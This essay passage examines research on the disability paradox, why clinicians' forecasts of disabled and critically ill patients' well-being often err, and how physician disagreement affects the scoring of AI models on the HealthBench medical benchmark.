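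More recent Australian data seem to show low quality of life among many disabled people, but they are harder to interpret. Hashmi, Keating and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, followed 3,724 people for up to ten years, all of whom had reported a disability in 2011. About 33% had high scores throughout, 36.5% had low scores throughout, 18.9% improved and 11.6% got worse. But the researchers calculated these scores by taking people's answers to questions on topics such as pain, energy, mood and physical function, and converting them into a utility using values the general public had given to different health states. A man who can't climb stairs loses points even if he doesn't mind. Using such scores to test whether disabled people have good lives therefore reintroduces the public's view of disability. The study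 also had no comparison group without disabilities.

Panel studies of this kind follow people who become disabled, so they can't show what happens to those who are disabled from birth. Replication Index describes a 2014 study by Kathleen Bogart in which people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with their lives than those who had acquired one. How long people had been disabled mattered less than whether they had been born disabled. This fits Barnes's distinction between the harm of becoming disabled and the harm of being disabled. A pianist who loses the use of her hands has to rebuild a life she had planned around playing the piano, which someone born without the use of their hands never has to do. But if the pianist is still less satisfied thirty years later, it is harder to attribute her loss to the transition alone.

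### Conflicting results from ALS

Some researchers have treated ALS as the most striking example of the disability paradox, because patients sometimes report satisfactory lives while losing the ability to move, speak and breathe. Other researchers took their study of 121 patients as a challenge to the paradox, because physical impairment and the speed of decline explained about 22% of the variation in emotional well-being. That still leaves most of the variation unexplained, so a doctor who knew only how impaired a patient was would often be wrong about how the patient felt.

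On average, ALS patients rate their lives much lower than healthy people do. *Coping as a resource to allow for psychosocial adjustment in fatal disease* covers 817 patients and 674 healthy people, who rated their lives on a scale from −5, as bad as the worst time in their life, to +5, as good as the best. Patients averaged 0.19 and healthy people 2.34. If we picked one person at random from each group, the patient would give the lower rating about 77 times in 100. Clinically relevant depression was also more common among patients (28.2% against 4.6%). Still, the average patient's rating was about halfway between their own best and worst times, so neither "ALS patients report good lives" nor "ALS makes life unbearable" summarizes these results well.

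Patients' reports of their quality of life can depend on what they are asked. In *Disease progression but not physical state per se determines mental wellbeing*, patients' physical condition was related to one measure of quality of life but not to another, which was based on each patient's own priorities. Patients who care most about their families may not see walking as central to how well their lives are going.

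Results also depend on which patients researchers study. *Ethical Principles in Patient-Centered Medical Care to Support Quality of Life* attributes the conflicting findings partly to the difference between newly diagnosed patients and long-term survivors. *Quality of life and depression in patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, which covers 314 patients in Poland, Germany and Sweden, links a longer time since diagnosis to less depression and, among men, to higher quality of life. Patients may have adapted, but those with slower-progressing disease or more support may also have been more likely to live long enough to be interviewed.

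### The part that circumstances play

The same disability can affect two people's lives very differently. Graham and Naci give the example of blindness, which may restrict someone less in an accessible city than in the countryside. In *Explaining the disability paradox*, Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues (2012) argue that the paradox seems to disappear once we take such circumstances into account.

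One study used a Swiss telephone survey of 18,760 people to look for pairs of characteristics that remained related after adjusting for all the others. Impairment was linked to how healthy people felt only through circumstances, such as social support, marriage and paid work, and through difficulty with daily activities. On this account, a wheelchair user with a supportive wife and good equipment may do most of what he wants and feel healthy, while an isolated man with the same impairment may not.

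However, the survey isn't a good test of severe disability. Fellinghauer and colleagues counted tiredness, poor sleep and obesity as impairments, so more than 70% of the participants had at least one. The survey measured how healthy people felt rather than how good they thought their lives were. It also questioned people only once, so it can't show whether support keeps an impairment from limiting someone or whether people with fewer limitations find it easier to marry and keep a job.

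Other data suggest that circumstances explain some of the loss but not all. *The wellbeing of women and men with and without disabilities* uses surveys from 27 low- and middle-income countries, in which disabled people reported lower well-being. In the countries with data on violence and discrimination, the researchers adjusted for exposure to both, and for wealth, education, marriage and whether people lived in a town or the countryside. This reduced the gap in life satisfaction by 11% to 24%, depending on sex and the severity of the disability. The rest may come from pain and other effects of the impairment itself, or from circumstances the researchers didn't adjust for, such as whether someone who needs a wheelchair has one.

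### What professionals were asked

Even accurate reports from disabled people can't show that a professional predicted badly unless the professional was trying to predict those reports. When clinicians talk about recovery, they often mean that a patient will regain consciousness or live independently. Graham and Naci contrast this with families, who tend to mean a life that the patient would find acceptable. A doctor who expects a "poor recovery" may be right about the patient's abilities without having considered whether the patient will enjoy life. Some questionnaires also encourage people to confuse abilities with quality of life. Pols and Limburg point out that the EuroQol, a widely used measure of quality of life, has people report whether they have problems walking about, not how they would rate their lives.

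Professionals may also be saying what they would choose for themselves. In a survey that Graham cites, 82% of healthcare professionals said they would not want to be kept alive in a vegetative state, in which patients are awake but seem unaware of anything, and 62% said the same of a minimally conscious state. In a separate survey of the public, the figures were 64% and about 41%, though many respondents were unsure. A doctor might refuse such a life because she expects to suffer, which is a forecast that a patient's experience could prove wrong. But she might also refuse it because she finds total dependence undignified or does not want to burden her family, and those reasons are not forecasts of that kind.

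That forecast is especially hard to check in these patients. Some people who seem to be in a vegetative state are aware, and can show it by imagining a game of tennis on request while researchers scan their brains. A few have used this method to answer yes-or-no questions. One man, whom doctors had presumed vegetative for 12 years, indicated that he was not in pain and enjoyed watching hockey on television. But most such patients can't answer questions even in a scanner, so someone else has to judge how their lives are going.

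*Quality of life in fatal disease* comes closer to a fair test of prediction. Researchers asked 89 ALS patients about their quality of life, depression and wish for a hastened death. They also asked 86 caregivers to judge the patient they looked after, and 102 healthy people to judge an imaginary patient. The patients reported satisfactory well-being, while the healthy judges expected lower quality of life and more depression. The judges were trying to estimate what patients felt, so a difference in values can't easily explain the gap. But the study doesn't show whether doctors would have done better.

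The surveys of professionals described earlier didn't collect predictions like these. Many professionals would plausibly underestimate the welfare that disabled patients report, since caregivers and the public do, but those surveys can't confirm it.

### Worse off, but by less than people imagine

The disability paradox can hold even if many disabled people are less satisfied than they used to be, as the panel studies suggest, because pessimists can be right that a condition makes life worse and still be badly wrong about how much worse. In Lacey and colleagues' study, which shows how this can happen, participants rated both the 25 conditions and their own quality of life. The table uses only those patients who said their illness was about the same as the one described.

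| Average rating, from 0 to 100 | Lung disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people's own lives | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| Patients' own lives | 72.3 | 75.9 |
| Healthy people's rating of the described illness | 54.4 | 63.6 |
| Difference between healthy people's and patients' lives | 10.4 | 6.8 |
| Loss that healthy people imagined | 28.3 | 19.1 |

Patients were worse off on average, but healthy people (meaning only those with neither lung disease nor diabetes) imagined a loss nearly three times as large as the difference between the groups. Lung disease does lower quality of life, but someone who planned a patient's care around a rating of 54 would underestimate how good most such patients' lives are.

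Some of this exaggeration probably comes from how the question is asked. The statistics that Lacey and colleagues report imply that lung patients rated a one-sentence description of breathlessness at roughly 58, only about three points higher than healthy people did, but rated their own lives, which included breathlessness, at 73. When people rate an illness, they may be thinking about the illness and not about the rest of a patient's life, such as a marriage, job and grandchildren. This matters for doctors because they usually read about the illness in a referral letter or chart before they meet the patient.

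People who are newly ill can make the opposite mistake. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* describes research in which newly disabled patients expected their quality of life to improve more than it did, although recalibration may have hidden some of the improvement. A professional who has learned only that "people adapt" could make the same mistake and promise a newly injured patient that they will regain more of their happiness than the Australian panel data suggest.

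### Mistakes on any standard

Some of the professional errors described earlier are errors whether or not self-report is the right standard. The beliefs that people with spinal cord injuries can't feel pain below the injury and that disabled women don't have sex are false under any theory of well-being.

Predictions about an attitude can also be wrong, whatever we think of the attitude itself. Few of the emergency staff Gerhart surveyed expected that they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, but nearly all the injured people were glad. Recalibration is an unlikely explanation, because the injured people weren't choosing a number on a scale. Lowered hopes might explain why they were glad, but then the staff should have expected their own hopes to fall too. The staff may have differed from the injured people in some relevant way, but the difference would have to be very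 large for their forecast to be accurate.

A severe disability alone also doesn't show that a patient would be better off dead. Graham argues that even if some disabled people overrate their lives, it is highly implausible that someone who sincerely calls her life good would be better off dead. This holds even if walking is valuable in itself and the patient has lost something important. Perhaps the patient's rating of 8 out of 10 should be a 6, but a life rated 6 is still worth living.

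Other disagreements are about values, such as the one between the South African pediatricians and mothers over a severely disabled but happy child. To show that the pediatricians were wrong, a critic would have to argue that happiness matters more than they think, or that their own wishes as parents are a poor guide to whether to treat such a child.

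## Why experience often fails to correct the judgment

Professional experience should correct a mistaken forecast, though it can't settle a disagreement about values. A nurse who expects paralyzed patients to be miserable should eventually meet enough contented ones to change her mind, but whether she does depends on which patients she meets and what she learns about them afterwards. Researchers have proposed several reasons why this learning fails, some supported by experiments and others only plausible.

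### Finding out what happened

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began with opposite attitudes to professional intuition. Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgment, while Klein studied the skills of experts such as firefighters. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer cues to what will happen, and the professional must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A pediatric nurse can sense that an infant is gravely ill because she has seen enough sick infants to recognize the signs, even if she can't say what they are.

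Laypeople may do as well as professionals when either condition fails, but the remedy differs. If nothing we can observe today indicates how someone will feel in ten years, nobody can predict it and feedback won't help. If there are signs but professionals never find out which patients did well, feedback might help a lot. A statistical rule can sometimes show which problem we have. For example, the formula judged pain in older people's faces better than observers did, which suggests there were signs that neither nurses nor laypeople had learned to use.

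The same professional can meet both conditions for one task and not for another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the rule. They cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that listed nurses and physicians among both the occupations whose experts perform well and those whose experts perform poorly. An intensive care doctor usually learns whether a patient left the hospital alive, but may never learn whether a patient who survived enjoys life.

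Doctors are better than relatives at predicting death in hospital, but no better at guessing what treatment a patient would want. Missing feedback would explain the difference, since doctors can seldom check their guesses about a patient's wishes. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because survival also depends more on medical facts than a patient's wishes do.

Weather forecasters get much better feedback, because they state a chance of rain and learn within a day whether it rained. In 1977, Murphy and Winkler reported in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities.

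But plentiful feedback doesn't remove every error. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. However, the channel gave a 20% chance of same-day rain 4,930 times, and it rained on only 5.5% of those occasions.

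The channel's software may have caused some of the errors. Forecasters changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a computer program adjusted the percentage to fit. A forecaster could therefore be right about the weather and still publish the wrong percentage. Human judgment seems to have helped overall, because calibration was much worse for forecasts of seven days or more, which people rarely adjusted. The forecasters also started with guidance from computer models, so feedback can't be the only reason for their success.

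Benson and Önkal report more direct evidence from a laboratory experiment in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before the last three. Those who received feedback on their calibration became better calibrated. Most doctors probably never get such feedback on their own prognoses. The experiment supports the idea that feedback can correct probabilities, though not specifically those about patients' welfare.

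Psychotherapists get feedback that is late and hard to interpret. In *The Clinician as Subject*, Ruscio gives the example of a client who misses several appointments and can't be reached. The therapist may have failed to win the client's trust, but the client may also have moved away or recovered. Clients are also more likely to tell the therapist how they feel when they are pleased than when they are not. Serious Scrabble players, by contrast, take notes on each play and can later use a computer to check whether there was a better one.

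Giving therapists more information may not be enough to correct their judgment. In *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues studied 170 therapists who treated 6,591 patients at an American university counseling center. Unlike most research on experience, the study followed the same professionals over time, for nearly five years on average. Patients filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms and daily functioning before each session, and therapists could see the scores.

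The average patient improved by 0.94 standard deviations, but this improvement shrank by 0.012 for each year of a therapist's experience. This decline is tiny, equivalent to one fewer successful outcome per 148 patients each year. About 39% of therapists got better results over time, and experienced therapists had slightly fewer patients drop out in the first two sessions.

This is evidence about treatment rather than judgment, and a therapist might become better at predicting who will recover without becoming better at helping them. But it suggests that professionals can have outcome data for years without improving. The therapists could use the scores as they chose, and a therapist can't tell from a falling score which decision made the difference. The center also didn't ask them to write down forecasts, which they could later have compared with the results.

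### The patients who stay

Even professionals who always learn their patients' outcomes may misjudge a condition, because the patients they see may not be typical of people who have it. In 1984, Cohen and Cohen described the "clinician's illusion," the mistake of thinking that a condition lasts longer than it usually does because long-term patients are overrepresented in the clinic.

Suppose a clinic takes 100 new patients a year. Ninety recover after one year, and ten stay ill for 20 years. Once the caseload is stable, the number of each kind of patient equals the number who arrive each year multiplied by the years they stay.

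| | New patients per year | Years each stays | Patients at any one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover in a year | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Stay ill for 20 years | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 100 | | 290 |

Long-term patients make up 200 of the 290, or 69% of the people whom a doctor sees there on a typical day, although only 10% of new patients become long-term cases. In general, if a share $p$ of new patients stay for $L$ years and the rest stay for $S$ years, the long-term share of the caseload is

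$$\frac{pL}{pL + (1-p)S}$$

The doctor could avoid most of the error by counting people instead of appointments. Over 20 years the clinic would treat 2,290 people, the 290 already there and 2,000 new ones. Only 400 of them, about 17%, would be long-term patients. But the doctor probably doesn't remember patients in those proportions, because a recovered patient might come for a few months and never return, while a long-term patient keeps coming for two decades.

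Lilienfeld and Lynn give schizophrenia as an example in *Errors/Biases in Clinical Decision Making*. For decades, psychologists and psychiatrists believed that people with the disorder almost always got worse. Later research showed that many of those living in the community stayed stable or improved. Clinicians had mostly seen "revolving door" patients, who relapsed repeatedly, and had seen much less of the people who were doing reasonably well.

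The history fits the illusion but doesn't test it directly. To do that, researchers would need to check whether clinicians with more lopsided caseloads are more pessimistic, or whether clinicians change their estimates after seeing a representative group of patients. The arithmetic is certain, but it is only plausible that clinicians fail to allow for it.

Staff who see people only in a crisis have an even more skewed view. If 80 of 100 people with the same disability go to an emergency department once every five years and the other 20 go four times a year, the 80 make 16 visits a year and the 20 make 80. The least healthy fifth then account for 83% of the visits. Even the healthier 80 come only on a bad day, so an emergency nurse could treat all 100 without ever seeing one of them on an ordinary day.

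Seeing a skewed sample of patients could be why emergency physicians expected life after a spinal cord injury to be worse than rehabilitation physicians did. Rehabilitation physicians may also see a skewed sample, since they see many patients during the months when those patients are improving.

More years on the job wouldn't solve this problem. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting where people learn something with the setting where they apply it. In a "kind" environment the two match, apart from chance differences. In a "wicked" one they differ systematically, as when a manager knows how well the applicants he hired performed but not how the rejected ones would have done. A larger sample reduces chance errors but may not correct a systematic mismatch. After 20 years in an emergency department, a nurse may hold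 the same beliefs she held after two, with more confidence.

If the clinician's illusion distorts professionals' judgments, laypeople should judge at least as well as professionals when the disabled people they know are more typical than those at the clinic. A man whose neighbor uses a wheelchair may see her leave for work every morning. But most laypeople know few people with any given condition, and their impressions may come mainly from imagination. The illusion should also make professionals generally gloomier about disability than the public, but the direct comparisons described earlier don't show that. This may be because skewed caseloads matter mostly in particular jobs, or because the public is equally gloomy for other reasons.

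The same effect should make doctors too hopeful about fatal illnesses. Patients who live for five years after diagnosis have many more appointments than patients who die in two months, so a doctor may come to think long survival is typical. This could have contributed to the optimism of the Chicago doctors who referred patients to hospices, but that study didn't test it.

### Predictions that come true because someone acts on them

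Hogarth and colleagues retell the story of an early 20th-century New York physician famous for spotting typhoid before other doctors could. He examined patients' tongues with his fingers and predicted that the patients would fall ill. They did, because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. Every correct prediction made him more confident in his method.

A doctor who withdraws life support from patients she expects to die is in a similar position. Suppose she expects 100 patients to die, but 20 of them would recover with continued treatment. If she withdraws life support from all of them, all 100 die, and every prediction appears correct. She could do this for thirty years without discovering any of her mistakes.

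According to *Burying our mistakes*, several studies have linked limits on treatment to a doctor's belief that the patient has little chance of surviving, for example less than 10%. As many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, but it's much harder to find out how many of these patients would otherwise have recovered.

One approach is to ask other experts. For *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, 38 specialists reviewed the cases of 1,431 people who had been comatose after their hearts stopped and who died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. The reviewers thought that 913 (63.8%) had had some chance of recovery, though "some chance" may mean a small one. The reviewers may also share the treating doctors' mistakes, since nobody sees how such patients would have fared with full life support.

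A better approach is to look at similar patients whose treatment continued. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking life-support decisions* (2024) reports on a study of nearly 1,400 American patients with severe traumatic brain injuries. Doctors typically ask the families of such patients to decide about life support within 72 hours. The researchers matched patients whose life support was withdrawn with patients whose life support continued. According to Mass General Brigham, more than 40% of the survivors whose life support continued recovered at least some independence. This figure excludes patients who died despite continued treatment. The two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't match, if doctors noticed signs at the bedside that nobody recorded.

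Withdrawing life support early also prevents doctors from learning whether the patient would have recovered. UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) reports that over a third of patients who were fully dependent on others three months after the injury were at least partly independent by the end of a two-year follow-up. The lead researcher, Shawn Eagle, says that patients who eventually recover well often don't start following commands until nearly two weeks after the injury, whereas withdrawal often happens in the first three days. Eagle also says that withdrawal is sometimes right, and a patient's own wishes may justify it whatever the prognosis.

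Doctors occasionally delay withdrawing treatment for a reason unrelated to the prognosis. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* mentions cases in which they waited so that the patient could donate organs, and the patient survived and recovered well. These cases show that a confident prognosis can be wrong, but they don't show how often this happens.

To learn which signs really predict a bad outcome, researchers need to study patients whose treatment was not withdrawn. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* covers 101 people at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and whose treatment continued for at least four weeks. About two thirds had a poor outcome a year later. Some patients who did well had shown a single warning sign, such as absent reflexes or an abnormal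 brain recording, but none had shown two or more within 14 days.

That is encouraging, but only about 33 patients had a good outcome. Even if two warning signs wrongly predicted a poor outcome for 5% of such patients, a study of 33 of them would have an 18% chance of finding no errors. "Poor outcome" on the scale used here also includes survivors who need help with walking and daily care, and some people with disabilities that severe say their lives are good.

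Of the reasons professionals fail to learn, only this one makes them look better than they are. It could exaggerate their advantage over laypeople whenever professionals influence treatment, as the doctors may have done in the San Francisco study. Those doctors may still have been better judges than the relatives, but the study can't show how much better doctors are at predicting what would happen if treatment continued, which is what families usually want to know.

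Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever turned out badly the first time and so never discover that the first result was unusual. A doctor whose first patient on a home ventilator was miserable may stop recommending home ventilators and never learn that other patients would have liked them.

### Thinking about the illness and forgetting the rest

When asked to imagine being paralyzed, most people think about the paralysis and overlook the music, friends and arguments about politics that would still be part of their lives, as well as how they might feel after getting used to a wheelchair. Psychologists call the tendency to exaggerate the importance of whatever one is thinking about the focusing illusion. It also affects how people imagine pleasant things. Someone buying a convertible may picture driving it in beautiful weather and forget about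 the rain. Hogarth and colleagues mention research by Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson on how people imagine future events.

Overlooking adaptation is a separate mistake from focusing too much on the disability, though the two often occur together. A person could remember that a paralyzed man still has his friends but wrongly assume that he'll be as upset in five years as he was in the first month. Someone else could know that people adapt and still overestimate how much of the day the man spends thinking about his legs.

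The evidence for these mistakes comes mostly from ordinary people, such as the healthy people who exaggerated how much worse lung disease and diabetes make life. The emergency staff who imagined having a spinal cord injury may have made the same mistakes, but the survey didn't test what they were thinking about. The focusing illusion is therefore a plausible explanation for professionals' misjudgments, but it still needs a direct test. Researchers could ask half of a group of doctors to describe a patient's ordinary Tuesday before rating his quality of life, and see whether they rated it higher than the other half did.

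Doctors can make this mistake even after meeting hundreds of patients, because an appointment is mostly about the illness. A lung specialist might talk to a woman about her breathing for fifteen years and never hear about her grandchildren. What people learn from living with one illness also doesn't seem to carry over to another, since lung and diabetes patients viewed each other's illness no more positively than healthy people did.

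If people misjudge patients' welfare because they know little about patients' daily lives, professionals should do no better than laypeople unless their work shows them how patients live. The evidence is mixed, which fits this explanation. Specialists shared patients' view of colostomies, but clinicians didn't share patients' view of macular degeneration. Nobody measured how much these specialists knew about their patients' daily lives, though, so the explanation could easily be something else.

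The illusion can't explain every gloomy answer, because the South African pediatricians who would rather have no child than a severely disabled one had just read that the child was generally happy. The panel studies also suggest that people with severe and lasting disabilities never regain much of their lost satisfaction, so there is less adaptation for professionals to overlook in these cases.

### Getting used to suffering

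People who see a lot of pain may come to need more evidence before they call something painful. This is one of the few explanations researchers have tested by experiment. In the experiment mentioned earlier, which Prkachin and colleagues describe, four groups watched zero, one, five or ten faces in strong pain before judging each new clip. The more faces people had watched, the less willing they were to say the next one showed pain, but their ability to tell pain from no pain didn't change.

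To separate ability from willingness, researchers use signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of painful clips that someone calls painful, and $F$ the share of painless clips that they call painful. A common way to measure the two is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first number, $d'$, measures how well someone tells the clips apart. The second, $c$, measures how reluctant they are to say "pain".

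Suppose a new nurse calls 84% of painful clips and 16% of painless ones painful. Her ability to tell them apart ($d'$) is about 2, and her threshold for calling a clip painful ($c$) is 0. Ten years later, she calls 69% of painful clips and 7% of painless ones painful. Her $d'$ is still about 2, but her $c$ has risen to about 0.5. She makes fewer false alarms, but she now misses 31% of the painful clips instead of 16%.

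The experiment shows that a threshold can shift within minutes. The same shift may happen over a career, but that is a guess, although some other evidence supports it. Prkachin and colleagues mention a 1984 study in which more experienced nursing students showed less sympathy and concern after watching simulated interviews with patients. They also describe a "numb" feeling that health workers commonly report, which may help them do painful procedures well.

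If habituation were the main problem, laypeople would rank patients about as well as professionals and give higher ratings, closer to the patients' own. The results for therapists who watched videos of shoulder pain roughly fit this pattern, but those for nurses who watched people with dementia don't. Exposure alone also can't explain why people who had lived with someone in chronic pain gave the highest ratings of the shoulder videos. It may matter that they loved the person they lived with, or that they weren't deciding whether to give opioids.

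In a 1997 experiment, training health professionals to recognize facial expressions of pain narrowed the gap between their ratings and patients' own but didn't close it. If their main problem was a high threshold for judging that someone is in pain, learning to read faces would leave much of it uncorrected.

### Hope and attachment

Caring about someone may also distort a judgment, though the direction is less obvious than it seems. A doctor who likes her patient may not want to believe that he is dying. Some relatives in San Francisco described a need to stay positive, which fits this idea. The evidence for doctors is weak. Julia Smith's account of her dying patient is persuasive, but it is one case, and in the Chicago data, doctors who had known their patients longer tended to be more pessimistic.

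Attachment seems to make people see more suffering when they judge pain. Prkachin and colleagues describe a study of older women with osteoarthritis in which husbands tended to rate the women's pain higher than the women did, while their rheumatologists rated it lower. So attachment doesn't simply make people's judgments more optimistic. A husband may hope that his wife will live for years and also worry that she hurts more than she admits.

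If attachment distorts professionals' forecasts, a doctor who has never met the patient should forecast more accurately than the patient's own doctor when both have the same information. An unrelated layperson with that information might at least come closer to the accuracy of the patient's doctor than a relative would. A hospital could test the first prediction by having a second doctor make a forecast from the chart and a recording of the examination. The Chicago study and others like it only compared doctors who happened to have known their patients for different lengths of time, and those patients may have differed in other ways. For example, doctors tend to have known patients with slowly progressing diseases for longer.

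### When experience does help

The results for the Chicago doctors and for psychologists suggest that experience sometimes helps. Poor feedback could explain why it helps psychologists so little. But that explanation also implies that doctors who had recently referred many patients to hospices should have predicted better, since they had presumably heard about many deaths, and those in Chicago didn't.

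Good feedback can also hide the benefit of experience. People who learn quickly soon stop improving, so doctors with one and twelve years of practice may perform equally well even if both learned a lot in their first months. That may explain why senior doctors in São Paulo performed no better than residents, since both groups did better than the relatives. A tie between junior and senior staff on patients' quality of life could instead be because neither group learned anything. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could include laypeople or, better, follow the same doctors from their first week.

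The remedy depends on what went wrong. Sending emergency staff a report on how their patients were doing a year later would supply missing feedback. It would also correct a skewed sample if the report included the people who never came back. But it couldn't show that a prognosis was wrong if the patient died because doctors acted on it.

Training could also give people the experience that their jobs don't. Hogarth and colleagues describe experiments in which participants watched a computer repeatedly simulate an uncertain process, then judged how likely various results were. They did quite well on problems that people usually get wrong. A nurse could read about the later lives of 100 typical patients, one after another, in an afternoon. The experiments didn't involve forecasts about patients, so a hospital that tried this would need to check whether it improved nurses' forecasts.

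## What agreement among experts shows in AI evaluation

Professionals who rate AI answers get even less feedback than those who treat patients, because the conversations they rate are often made up. When developers can't measure raters' accuracy, they usually measure how often the raters agree, which doesn't show how often they are right. Physicians agree fairly often on narrow questions, such as whether an answer contains a particular warning. Psychiatrists have agreed much less about how good a reply is overall.

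### How HealthBench turns opinions into scores

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well AI models answer questions about health. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians practicing in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). It contains 5,000 conversations, and physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that there are 48,562 criteria in all and that a language model generated most of the conversations.

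Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, explains the scoring with an example. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. Each criterion for a good answer carries points, with negative points for faults. A second AI model, the grader, decides separately for each criterion whether the answer meets it. The score is then

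$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all the criteria that the answer meets}}{\text{sum of the positive points available}}$$

The table shows the scores for the answer in the documentation and for an invented worse answer, which doesn't address the woman's fear and includes a made-up medical detail.

| Criterion | Points | Documentation's answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she might need insulin | 5 | 5 | 5 |
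| Gives instructions for monitoring safety | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Recommends asking a professional about doses | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 22/22 = 1 | 8/22 = 0.36 |

Physicians' opinions affect the score through both the criteria and the points. If the worse answer had ignored the woman's fear but made nothing up, it would have scored 16/22, or 0.73. If addressing the fear had been worth 12 points instead of 6, the same answer would have scored 16/28, or 0.57. So physicians could agree completely about what an answer contains and still disagree about how good it is.

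Scores also depend on which model grades the answers. OpenAI used GPT-4.1, which agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. When Inspect Evals ran all 5,000 conversations with a smaller grader, GPT-4o again scored 0.32, but the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22 instead of 0.16. The gap between the two models shrank from 0.16 to 0.10, although the physicians' criteria were the same.

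Physicians who wrote answers without AI did badly on this test, scoring 0.13. Those who could use OpenAI's models from April 2025 scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness, so a doctor who replies with three correct sentences will miss a lot of points. The low score therefore doesn't show that doctors give bad advice by doctors' own standards.

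OpenAI has since added other tests alongside HealthBench. HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, covers questions that clinicians ask in their own work. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations, and *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that the scoring adjusts for answer length. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 out of 100, compared with 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians. The article also notes that OpenAI built the test it used to compare its own models with doctors.

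OpenAI worked with more than 80 licensed experts on a separate mental health test, which it released in September 2026 and describes in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still had sections on both HealthBench and MentalHealthBench. Anthropic and Meta have also tested their models with HealthBench, according to *HealthBench-Psych* (2026). The opinions of the original 262 physicians therefore still influence how several companies measure their models.

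### Where physicians disagree

To check the grader, OpenAI also had physicians grade answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. In each case, physicians judged whether one answer met one criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases.

The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of the time, so the real physicians did better than chance, but not by much. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is roughly 0.36. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether AI models' answers were correct. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.61. Physicians may find it easier to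 agree on whether an answer is correct than on whether it explains something well enough for a worried patient.

Borgohain and Mariathas also cite OpenAI's figure of 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, which seems too low if physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases. The range probably refers to a different statistic, macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight even when one is much rarer. Borgohain and Mariathas report macro-F1 scores between physicians of 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme. Random marking would score about 0.5, so 0.57 is very weak agreement.

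Borgohain and Mariathas found that little of the disagreement among physicians came from some being stricter than others. They counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then estimated how much of the variance in these labels came from the physician and how much from the criterion. The physician's identity explained 2.4%, the criterion explained 15.8%, and neither explained the remaining 81.8%. Physicians typically differed from the average by about seven percentage points in how often they marked a criterion as met. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

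Some of the remaining 81.8% must come from real differences between answers, although Borgohain and Mariathas attribute all of it to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and grading inconsistently from one occasion to the next. One answer may clearly contain a warning that another lacks, and their statistical model had no separate term for such differences. The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the variance comes from disagreement. When two physicians grade the same case, the variance between them is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11, and the total variance was 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up about 62% of the total. Almost none of it is due to strictness. The physicians mostly disagreed about particular cases, so replacing the strict ones would barely help.

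Missing information made disagreement more likely. In a separate exercise, physicians had labeled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of those with only medical uncertainty. When the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, they disagreed on 28.0%, and the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times those for cases with no uncertainty. Suppose someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache without giving their age or saying whether they have kidney disease. A physician who pictures a healthy student may approve of an answer that a physician who pictures an 80-year-old finds reckless.

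This suggests that developers could reduce disagreement by adding details to the conversations. The effect would probably be small, since these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. It could also make the test less realistic, because people who ask a chatbot about ibuprofen often leave out their age.

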